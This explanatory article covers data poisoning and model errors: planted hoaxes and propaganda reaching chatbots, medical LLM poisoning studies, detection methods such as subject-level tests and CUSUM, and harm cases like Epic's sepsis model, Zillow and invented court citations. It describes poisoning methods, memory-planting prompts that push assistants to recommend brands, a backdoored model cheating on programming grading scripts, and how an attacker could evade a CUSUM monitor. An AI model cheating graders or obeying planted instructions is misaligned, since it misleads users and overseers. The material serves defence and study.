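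Genuine pages about Trump vastly outnumber the false ones, but hardly any of them mention rabies. In one screenshot, the user had typed "when did trump die of rabies", and the pages that best matched those words were about the hoax. The risk depends on how many genuine pages answer a particular question, and there may be few even when the question is about a famous person. AdNews reports that the false summary also appeared when users simply asked whether the president was dead. Genuine pages answering that question are probably scarce too, since news sites seldom publish articles confirming that a living person is alive.

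Members of r/poisonai also concentrated on one story, repeating it with the same date and characters, whereas Poison Fountain supplies endless unrelated errors. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, partly blames the AI for combining its sources badly.

DuckDuckGo corrected the result and planned further updates, saying that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company left the forum alone because it was clearly satire. People visiting the forum would probably agree, but DuckDuckGo's summary gave the claim without the surrounding jokes.

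Current models often do poorly on questions that contain a false claim. In the Stanford HAI study, researchers changed one detail in some of their news questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. The four chatbots they tested this way scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time.

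### Planted claims in ordinary chatbots

Propagandists look for the same kind of gap, a subject with few reliable pages, which researchers call a data void. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the pro-Russian Pravda network. Lawfare reports that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time, often citing a Pravda article directly. The citations show that at least some of the claims came through live search, though the network's pages may also have affected training data.

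Lawfare's example of a data void is Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish fighter pilot who, according to Russian state media, had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Because Hansen did not exist, there was no accurate page about him until fact-checkers wrote one. NewsGuard chose claims that Pravda had promoted, so the one-third figure does not measure how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions. The companies have also replaced most of those models since.

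Companies selling products use the method too. The journalist whose invented web page Schneier mentioned had used it to make chatbots call him a champion hot-dog eater. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes a more worrying case, in which AI answers used a fake study that a company had put online to review a medical product.

### Wrong numbers from sensors and records

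Many models take only numbers from instruments and databases as input. Suppose the dosing tool recommends 10 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, so a child who weighs 20 kg should get 200 mg. If the clinic buys a new scale that records pounds, the tool receives 44 and recommends 440 mg. The calculation is correct, but the weight is in the wrong unit. A check for impossible weights would miss the error because many patients weigh 44 kg, while a check against the child's age might catch it.

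Failing sensors can be harder to spot because their errors are smaller. A hospital alert might go off at a temperature of 38.0 °C. If healthy patients' readings average 36.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, about one reading in 740 sets off a false alarm. A thermometer that reads 0.6 °C too high raises this to one in 15, and the nurses will soon complain. If it reads 0.6 °C too low, a patient at 38.5 °C shows up as 37.9 °C and no alarm sounds. The second fault is more dangerous, and it could last for months because it causes fewer alarms.

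Renaming a database field can stop a model from receiving that information for every record at once. Suppose an update to the hospital's database renames the column that holds kidney results. The dosing tool can't find the old name and, like many systems, fills the gap with an average value. The average is close enough for most patients, but the tool treats patients with failing kidneys as healthy and recommends the full dose. Stopping with an error message would have been safer, but developers often fill gaps automatically so that one missing test does not block a prediction.

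Such faults were common well before chatbots. For their 2021 paper *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as health care and wildlife conservation in India, Africa and the United States. They coined the term "data cascades" for data problems that compound and cause harm later, and 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one. In one example, a drop of oil or water blurred a medical image, and a model could mistake the blur for cancer. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the 92% can't be generalized to the whole industry. The study also found that these faults often stayed hidden for a long time, as with the thermometer and the missing column.

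The faulty readings may remain in the database after engineers replace the thermometer. If the hospital later trains a new version of the model on those readings, the error becomes part of the model's parameters, and correcting the input no longer removes it.

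## Why average test scores miss the damage, and which checks find it

Suppose that 1% of the questions in a medical test concern one drug, and that a poisoned update raises a model's error rate on those questions from 5% to 45%. The overall error rate rises by 1% of 40 points, or 0.4 points. If the model gets about 5% of all questions wrong, its error rate on a test of 1,000 questions typically differs from the true rate by

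$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{1000}}\approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 points, so the damage is smaller than the ordinary effect of luck. Only about ten of the 1,000 questions concern the drug. A tester who asks 100 questions about the drug alone should see about 45 wrong answers instead of five, which luck cannot explain.

A longer general test could also detect the 0.4-point rise, but it would need roughly 47,000 questions for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of doing so.

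### False medical articles in a training set

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested whether standard medical exams reveal poisoning. They used GPT-3.5 to write false articles and planted them in The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used to train language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications), and the 60 topics came up in about 4.5% of the collection's documents.

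The researchers then trained six models with 1.3 billion parameters. In each, false articles on one field made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. They trained a seventh model the same way but without the false articles. They gave each model the openings of passages about a medical concept, such as its risks or treatment, and judged by hand whether the completed passages could harm a patient. The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, on other medical topics.

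Next, the researchers looked for the smallest share of poisoned data that still had a measurable effect. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the study as finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The increase is almost certainly in percentage points. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this share contained wrong information, and a relative rise of 4.8% would have moved the rate only from about 6.7% to 7%, far too little to detect in the hundreds of passages the team reviewed.

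The result is also statistically borderline. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 26 tries. A search for the smallest share of false text that has a significant effect tends to end at a borderline result, so 0.001% is not a natural threshold. That figure is a share of all the training text. If vaccines come up about as often as one of the 60 topics, the false articles were on the order of 1% of the text that mentions vaccines.

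The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on five medical tests. Alber and colleagues report that the tests had between 265 and 4,183 questions. On the smallest test, the sampling error is about three points for a model that gets half the answers right. The tests also cover all of medicine in multiple-choice form, but the harm appeared in free text about particular topics. Models this small may have scored poorly to begin with, which would leave the poison little room to lower their scores.

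Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) note in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that today's leading models score close to the maximum on licensing-style questions, and that some of these questions may have been in their training data.

The study was limited to models with up to 4 billion parameters and one training collection. The team trained its own models, although NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, describes the attack as injecting false text into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. None of the team's models had learned to follow instructions as chatbots do, which may be why a cautionary prompt and relevant research abstracts did not significantly reduce harmful answers. Further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers did not help significantly either.

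The researchers estimated that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 would need 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay the same as models grow, which the 250-document backdoor experiment gives reason to doubt.

### Screening answers against known medical facts

Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks a model's answers, whatever data the model learned from. GPT-4 breaks each passage into short claims of the form "drug, may treat, disease". Software then looks for each claim's closest match in a knowledge graph, a database of concepts joined by known relations. Their graph has 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relations, and the screen treats a claim with no match as suspect. The graph contains hardly any negative facts, so the software reverses the result for negative claims. It accepts "aspirin does not treat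 hemorrhagic stroke", for example, because the graph has no relation in which aspirin treats this kind of stroke.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The second figure makes the screen look more practical than it is. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%, and together the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If a hospital's model gave 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, the screen would catch 46 of those at the same rates but also flag about 535 harmless answers, so only one flagged answer in 13 would be harmful.

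Some of these false alarms probably come from true statements that the graph lacks. Because the graph draws on articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, it could also take in false claims from the literature.

### Testing one subject at a time

Subject-level testing means asking enough questions about each important subject to score it separately. It needs verified answers and a list of subjects chosen in advance. If testers pick out subjects after seeing the results, they may mistake a low score caused by chance for damage. If they test 100 undamaged subjects with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about five will look damaged on average.

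A stricter rule for flagging subjects makes false alarms rare. Suppose the model normally gets 5% wrong on every subject, and testers ask 100 questions on each. If they flag only subjects with 15 or more wrong answers, the chance of any false alarm across 100 undamaged subjects is a little over 1%. They would still flag a subject with a 45% error rate almost every time. This test requires 10,000 questions with checked answers.

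Testers with a smaller set of questions can start with subjects where errors are dangerous and accurate text is scarce. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that specific medicines were among the rarest, while depression and stroke were among the most common. Where the training data is public, testers can also look for subjects on which much of the text is false. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found that two models' support for disputed medical claims followed the share of documents backing each claim more closely than the number of those documents.

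Whether a test detects the damage depends on which questions it includes. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts by editing models' parameters directly instead of corrupting their training data. The edited models predicted ordinary text as well as before. But when the researchers gave Llama 3 8B a false statement linked to each of 1,048 medical exam questions, the edited model's answers differed from the original's 36% of the time.

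In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on text containing false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. On 14,042 general questions grouped by subject, it scored 0.46 points higher overall than a version trained only on instructions and answers, but 16 points lower on global facts and 15 points lower on abstract algebra. The two versions had different kinds of training, so the false capitals do not explain all of these losses, and they can hardly explain the one in algebra. But a developer who checked only the average would have seen no sign of a problem.

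Testers should ask about each subject in several ways. In the *Diagnosing our datasets* experiments, every model denied any evidence of microchips in vaccines, but when the researchers asked how vaccines contain microchips, two models gave technical-sounding claims. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts that inflated arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests, but police had charged only 24 people over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of 36 answers asserted arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Answers could do so without repeating the false number, so a test that looked only for that number would miss them.

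A right-or-wrong score also doesn't show which facts are close to flipping. Tian and Rizoiu had models answer yes-or-no questions, and a fixed program used the answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. After training on 500 false statements per country, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. Of the 18 rounds in which the program's pick changed from the true capital to the planted one, 12 came from those 15 cases. In a smaller model, the true answer's average lead in cases that still passed the direct test had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. Recording this lead, instead of only the winner, would have given early warning.

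These tests miss most backdoors, and inspecting the planted data on its own can also mislead. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. With only these examples, the model misbehaved about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before training. When they added clean examples that carried an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating instruction and did not change under the ordinary one. The clean examples probably taught the model to link the bad behaviour to the cheating instruction, as a backdoor does.

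### Comparing each version with an older one

Another check is to put the same questions to each new version and to an older one. This requires an archived copy of the old model and questions that never enter the training data. Hospitals can also use questions that others have built. The Italian news report *Così l'IA medica diffonde fake cliniche* (AGI, 2026) describes a study that tested nine language models with false medical claims hidden in hospital notes, forum myths and short clinical cases. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, said hospitals and developers could use the same material to measure whether later versions repeat false claims less often.

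A model's answers change between versions for many reasons. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. If 250 of 1,000 answers change, and the changes help and hurt equally often, chance alone can easily move the total score by 16 questions. Counting changes subject by subject is therefore more useful than comparing totals.

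Developers should also keep using the same older version for comparison for a long time. Suppose corrupted data raises the error rate on one subject by two points at every monthly update. On a test of 100 questions, two points are within the sampling error, so a developer who compares each version only with the previous one may never see a problem. After a year, the error rate is 24 points higher than the archived version's. But comparing against the archived version fails if it was already poisoned, because the two models will then share the same errors.

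### Watching for changes in the inputs

Developers can test a model's inputs without knowing whether its outputs are right. Guan and colleagues define the test as a comparison between a reference period and a recent one. An alarm sounds when

$$\delta(P_{\text{ref}},\,P_{\text{cur}}) > \varepsilon$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ and $P_{\text{cur}}$ are the distributions of the inputs in the two periods, $\delta$ is some measure of the difference between them and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the operator will accept.

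The thermometer that reads 0.6 °C too low causes fewer fever alarms, so nurses may not notice the fault. A check on the average reading would find it. Healthy patients' readings have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, so the average of 100 readings normally varies by only 0.04 °C, and a drop of 0.6 °C is 15 times that. If someone renames the kidney column in the hospital's database, the share of missing kidney results jumps to 100% overnight. A check that runs only after software has filled the gaps with an average value may miss this, although identical values for every patient would still be suspicious.

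The test cannot find poison already in the model's parameters, because patients and questions look the same as before. It also responds to harmless changes, such as a clinic taking on younger patients. Guan and colleagues describe a similar test on a model's outputs, which could reveal that a dosing tool has started to recommend higher doses on average. But an error that affects one patient in 200 would barely change that average.

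### Adding up small deviations

A small, lasting decline may never look alarming in any one week. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, adds up the small excesses. Let $x_t$ be the number of wrong answers in week $t$ and $\mu$ the normal number. The running sum is

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k\big)$$

and an alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ absorbs ordinary variation. A common choice is half the smallest rise worth catching.

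Suppose testers ask a dosing tool 100 similar questions about one drug every week and normally see five wrong answers. To catch a rise to eight, they set $k$ to 1.5, and to keep false alarms rare, they set $h$ to 8. Each week, the sum changes by the number of wrong answers minus 6.5. In the example below, the damage begins in week 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
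| Wrong answers | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The alarm sounds in week 10, although no single week had more than nine wrong answers. A simpler rule that sounds the alarm whenever one week has 12 or more wrong answers would give a false alarm about once in four and a half years and take about ten weeks on average to detect the rise from five to eight a week. By a rough calculation, the running sum takes about six weeks and gives a false alarm about once in seven years.

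The method depends on a trustworthy normal error rate. If testers measure that rate after the damage has begun, the baseline will include the damage, and resetting the baseline after every update can hide a slow decline. An attacker who knows the settings could also hold the error rate at 6%, just below the allowance, and the sum would almost always fall back to zero.

### When the true outcome is known only months later

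The weekly test is quick because the testers already know the right answers. In everyday use, the right answers may take much longer to arrive. Suppose a corrupted update worsens a hospital model that predicts whether patients will die within six months. Complete outcomes for the first affected patients arrive 26 weeks later. If the running sum then needs six weeks of results, it triggers an alarm 32 weeks after the update. At 50 patients a week, the hospital has by then assessed 1,600 people with the faulty model.

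Judging the model early, on whatever outcomes are available, can be misleading. Three months after the update, the hospital knows the six-month outcome only for patients who have already died. Judged on them alone, a model that predicts death for everyone would look perfect. A fairer early check counts deaths within 30 days for all patients who entered at least 30 days ago, although a model can be right about the first month and wrong about the next five. Doctors can also review a random sample of the model's recommendations each week. This doesn't depend on outcomes, but it takes up their time.

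Some errors go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds 250 poisoned images to the million images used to train a lung cancer detection model. The model starts to miss early cancers in certain groups of patients. The pattern of missed cases resembles familiar inequalities in health care, and nobody finds the cause until researchers review patient records years later.

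### Telling corruption from ordinary ageing

A falling score is weak evidence of poisoning because most models get worse with time anyway. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data, tested it at randomly chosen later dates and divided its error on those dates by its initial error. Error grew over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although they had picked datasets with no abrupt changes.

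Some models declined gradually. One neural network was accurate for about a year and then failed quickly, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew. Vela and colleagues concluded that drift in the data should not by itself decide when to retrain, which is sound advice. They also concluded that drift cannot fully explain ageing, but this goes too far, because a fixed model's expected error can change only if the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them change. Their results show that such changes can be too subtle to notice in the data, and that they affect some models more than others.

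*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) found equally large differences between clinical prediction models trained in different ways, measuring their decline on hospital records from Duke. A model trained on only the most recent year lost 11.5% of its performance in two years, while the paper's proposed method lost 2.64%. Over eight years, losses ranged from 1.77% to 24.8%, but the method with the smallest loss also had the worst starting performance. A developer therefore needs to know how quickly a particular kind of model normally loses performance before treating a decline as suspicious.

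As a model ages, its performance can also decline mainly for one group of patients, as it does under targeted poisoning. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for subgroups with unusually large drops in performance, then tests whether changes in particular variables explain them. A drop that these changes explain is probably drift, but an unexplained one is a reason to inspect the training data.

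To help tell ageing from other damage in a language model, testers can split each subject into questions whose answers have changed since training and questions whose answers have not. Ageing mostly affects the first group, and its typical wrong answer was once right. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites research in which models did much worse on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, often because they gave the outdated answer. Ageing would not explain why a model starts to call Marseille the capital of France, because the right answer has not changed since training.

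A poisoned model may score lower because it has forgotten things, since training on new material can erase old knowledge even when the material is true. The best way to separate forgetting from the effect of false content is to train a second copy on the same amount of truthful text. Tian and Rizoiu did this for the model that learned false capitals. Its overall score was 4.39 points below the original model's but only 0.31 points below the truthful copy's, a gap small enough to be chance. In another test, with a false fact about the spleen, the poisoned model scored 8 points below the original and 0.2 points below the truthful copy. Nearly all of the general decline therefore came from extra training, as in the experiment with 52 poisoned facts.

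Running a second copy of a large model is expensive, and developers need text they know to be true. A cheaper first step is to give the archived model and the current one the same archived inputs. If only the current version fails, an update caused the problem. If both still answer correctly, the system is probably now receiving bad input, such as readings from a broken sensor or a false web page. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes how AI agents that keep notes between sessions can also become less reliable as those notes drift, even though their parameters never change. Repeating the test with an empty memory would show whether the notes are responsible.

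## How wrong outputs lead to wrong decisions and losses

A wrong output does no damage until a person or another system acts on it. The number of extra bad decisions that a faulty model causes is therefore a product of four quantities:

$$\text{bad decisions} = N \times \Delta e \times a \times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $\Delta e$ the rise in the error rate, $a$ the share of wrong outputs that people act on, and $u$ the share of those actions that nobody catches in time.

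Suppose a model makes a million recommendations a month, and a corrupted update raises its error rate from 2% to 3%. That adds 10,000 wrong recommendations a month. If users follow 40% of them, and colleagues or later checks catch three quarters of the resulting 4,000 actions, 1,000 bad decisions remain each month, or 6,000 if nobody sees the fault for half a year. A test that found the fault after six weeks, about as long as the running sum of weekly errors took in the dosing example, would have limited the total to about 1,400.

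The new errors are harder to notice because the model already made some. At the same rates, the original 2% error rate led to 2,000 bad decisions a month. If one victim in 100 complains, complaints rise from 20 a month to 30, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation.

A company can also miscount bad decisions by measuring $a$ and $u$ separately. Suppose half of the 10,000 wrong recommendations are absurd and half are plausible. Users follow 10% of the absurd ones and 70% of the plausible ones, and checks catch 90% of the absurd ones and 60% of the plausible ones. On average, users follow 40% of the errors and checks catch 75%, which suggests 1,000 bad decisions. The actual total is 1,450, with 50 from the absurd errors and 1,400 from the plausible ones. An error that convinces the user often gets past the checks too, so the company has to measure $u$ among the errors that users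 followed.

Total losses equal the number of bad decisions multiplied by the average loss per bad decision. This average can hide rare but severe harm. Of the 6,000 bad decisions, 5,994 might waste ten minutes each while the other six each put a patient in hospital.

### When errors do not cancel out

Mistakes made by many firms roughly balance only if the firms make different mistakes. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 5% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their models err independently, all three reject about one good applicant in 8,000, and almost every good applicant can get a loan somewhere. If all three use the same model and the same data about each applicant, they all reject the same one in 20. Each lender's own error rate is 5% either way, so none of them would see anything unusual in its figures.

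The same thing happens to forecasts. Suppose $n$ firms estimate the price of a house, the error of each has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two firms' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average estimate is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If ten firms are each typically 5% off and their errors are independent, their average is typically 1.6% off. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically 4.5% off, and adding a thousand more firms would barely improve it.

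Many organisations rely on the same supplier's model. Epic Systems, a health software company, sells a model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 US hospitals were using the current version in August 2025. A fault in a central update could reach many of them at once, but the errors could differ between health systems because Epic lets each one adjust the model to its own past patients.

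Firms that use different models can also share errors, because a single event may disrupt all of their models. Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing research firm Zonda, told Builder that "COVID broke our models" (*Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*).

Errors spread further when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose the company in the first example copies half of its model's recommendations into an ordering program that acts on every one. Each month, 5,000 of the extra errors then become orders without a user questioning them. If staff later catch three quarters of these, 1,250 bad orders remain, more than the 1,000 bad decisions made by human users. Repairing the model does not correct those orders or any other copies of its errors.

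An error can also have a larger effect when another program uses the model's output. If a credit model gives an applicant a score of 648 when the right score is 652, it is wrong by less than 1%. But a loan program that refuses everyone below 650 will refuse this applicant, and the loan officer will see the refusal but not the score.

### Harm traced to poisoned data: very few cases

Published evidence of harm falls into three groups: harm traced to poisoned data, harm from model errors with other causes, and simulated harm. To trace harm to poisoned data, an investigator has to show that someone corrupted the data, that the corruption changed an output, and that a person lost something by acting on that output. No published case of an injured patient or a measured financial loss appears to meet all three conditions.

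Some incidents come close to showing that poisoning caused a loss. Chatbots told real users about bixonimania, a made-up disease planted in an experiment, and OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* lists this as an incident that caused harm. However, the entry describes only effects that false medical information could have, such as anxiety, and identifies no particular person who suffered them. Microsoft lost a product when it withdrew its chatbot Tay, but poisoning explains only some of Tay's offensive posts.

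The shortage of cases could mean that harmful poisoning is rare, or that it is hard to prove. Victims seldom know why a model was wrong, the companies that could find out have little reason to publish their findings, and poisoned data can look exactly like accidental errors. The evidence does not show which explanation matters more.

Recommendation systems are a likely place for such harm, because outsiders supply much of their data and can profit from changing it. Suppose a shop ranks products by average rating. Product A has 20 genuine ratings that average 3.5 stars, and product B has 200 that average 4.0. Twelve fake five-star ratings raise A's average to 4.06 and put it above B. If A had started with 200 ratings, the same 12 fake ones would have raised its average only to 3.58. Other systems recommend what customers with similar tastes liked, and attackers can create fake accounts that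 imitate those customers.

Now suppose that 500 people a month buy whichever product is ranked first, and that A is worth $6 less to each of them than B. Together the buyers lose $3,000 a month, but no single buyer loses enough to investigate. The seller of B has the strongest reason to investigate, having lost 500 sales a month, but the shop can find the cause more easily because it can see when the ratings arrived and which accounts they came from. If neither investigates, the ranking could stay wrong for years.

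Companies have tried to manipulate AI assistants in this way. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional instructions in an AI assistant's memory. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. A typical prompt told the assistant to treat a brand as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

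If an assistant stores such an instruction, one click can affect many later answers, including answers about health or money, because companies in both fields took part. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time. The researchers counted attempts, and ITPro does not report any customer losing money, so the case shows real poisoning but no measured harm. ITPro also warns that poisoned data in supply chain models could halt production lines, but gives no example.

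### Model errors with other causes: sepsis alerts

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the model calculated a risk score from a patient's records and alerted staff if the score was high. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the scores with what had happened during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

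Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and Epic's prediction model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

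The gap came mainly from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. Epic had also treated a clinician's intervention, such as ordering antibiotics, as the start of the illness. The model therefore learned to recognise sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. No attacker was involved, but the labels, much like mislabelled data, were a poor record of who was ill and when. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

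Doctors recognised many of the 1,709 missed cases without the model, and the study did not estimate how many deaths or complications the misses caused. It did show that the model added little, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The 6,128 false alarms, about 19 a day, certainly took up staff time, and each could distract from a patient who really was ill.

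Any hospital with the model could have found the problem by comparing old scores with old records. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them first. The Michigan study appeared about three years after the model's release. Epic released a revised version in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version scored between 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.83 in outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, though those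 hospitals probably needed it most.

Wong and colleagues tested the revised version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
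| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The revised version was better than the original at every site. In the same test, the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. But at these thresholds the revised version still missed 40% of cases, and at least 75% of its alerts were wrong at three of the four sites. A shared model also needs local checks. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the software would not have warned its staff.

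### Model errors with other causes: Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website, bought, renovated and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. It used an algorithm and human pricing analysts to decide what to offer. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business. It had written off $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the next quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

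Zillow's write-off comes to about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, so the overpayment was about 8% of that price.

Pricing errors of this kind don't cancel out, even if the algorithm's offers are right on average. Suppose it offers 5% too much for half of the homes and 5% too little for the other half. Owners tend to accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the buyer pays up to 5% too much on average. The problem is worse when the market moves quickly, because owners may learn of a change in local prices before the algorithm's offers reflect it.

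The algorithm probably was not the only cause of Zillow's losses. A court order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), summarises shareholders' allegations about Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with rival home buyers. Purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to buy homes faster. On a $400,000 home, that is $28,000, nearly as much as the average write-off. The typical increase must have been smaller than the maximum, and the claim is an allegation, so these figures do not establish how much of the losses managers caused. But their decisions could have cost as much as bad predictions.

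Zillow lost the most. Its home-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021, while its main internet business earned $545 million (Zillow, 2022). Part of this loss would have occurred without the pricing errors, because the division also paid for renovation, staff and loans. The company cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its shareholders sued, and Bishop (2026), in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*, reports that the company agreed in October 2026 to pay them $212.5 million, subject to court approval. People who had sold their homes to Zillow at inflated prices gained from the same errors.

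Zillow was best placed to notice the problem, but it could measure an error only when it resold the home. In the third quarter it bought three homes for every one it sold, so it was buying much faster than it could check its prices. The losses became public within about a year of the period in which the shareholders say Zillow was trying to catch up. This was faster than with the sepsis model, probably because Zillow itself lost money on its model's mistakes and had to report the losses every quarter.

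A rival, Opendoor, faced a similar suit from investors, who claimed that it had misrepresented its pricing algorithm's ability to adapt to changing markets. In 2025 it agreed to pay them $39 million while denying wrongdoing, according to Meenan (2025), in *Court Report*.

### Model errors with other causes: invented court citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, with names, dates and quotations, and people then cite them in legal documents. This can happen without data poisoning. Legal citations follow a fixed pattern, so a language model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that does not exist.

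In the best-known example, Mata v. Avianca (2023), two lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim cited at least six nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had generated. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

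That account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and generally leaves out allegations that no court confirmed. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

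The true number of invented citations is certainly higher than the database's count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many go unspotted, that judges do not mention all those they spot, and that most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom reach public databases. The database counts errors that people acted on and a court later caught. It cannot count those nobody caught, or the much larger number that careful lawyers removed before filing.

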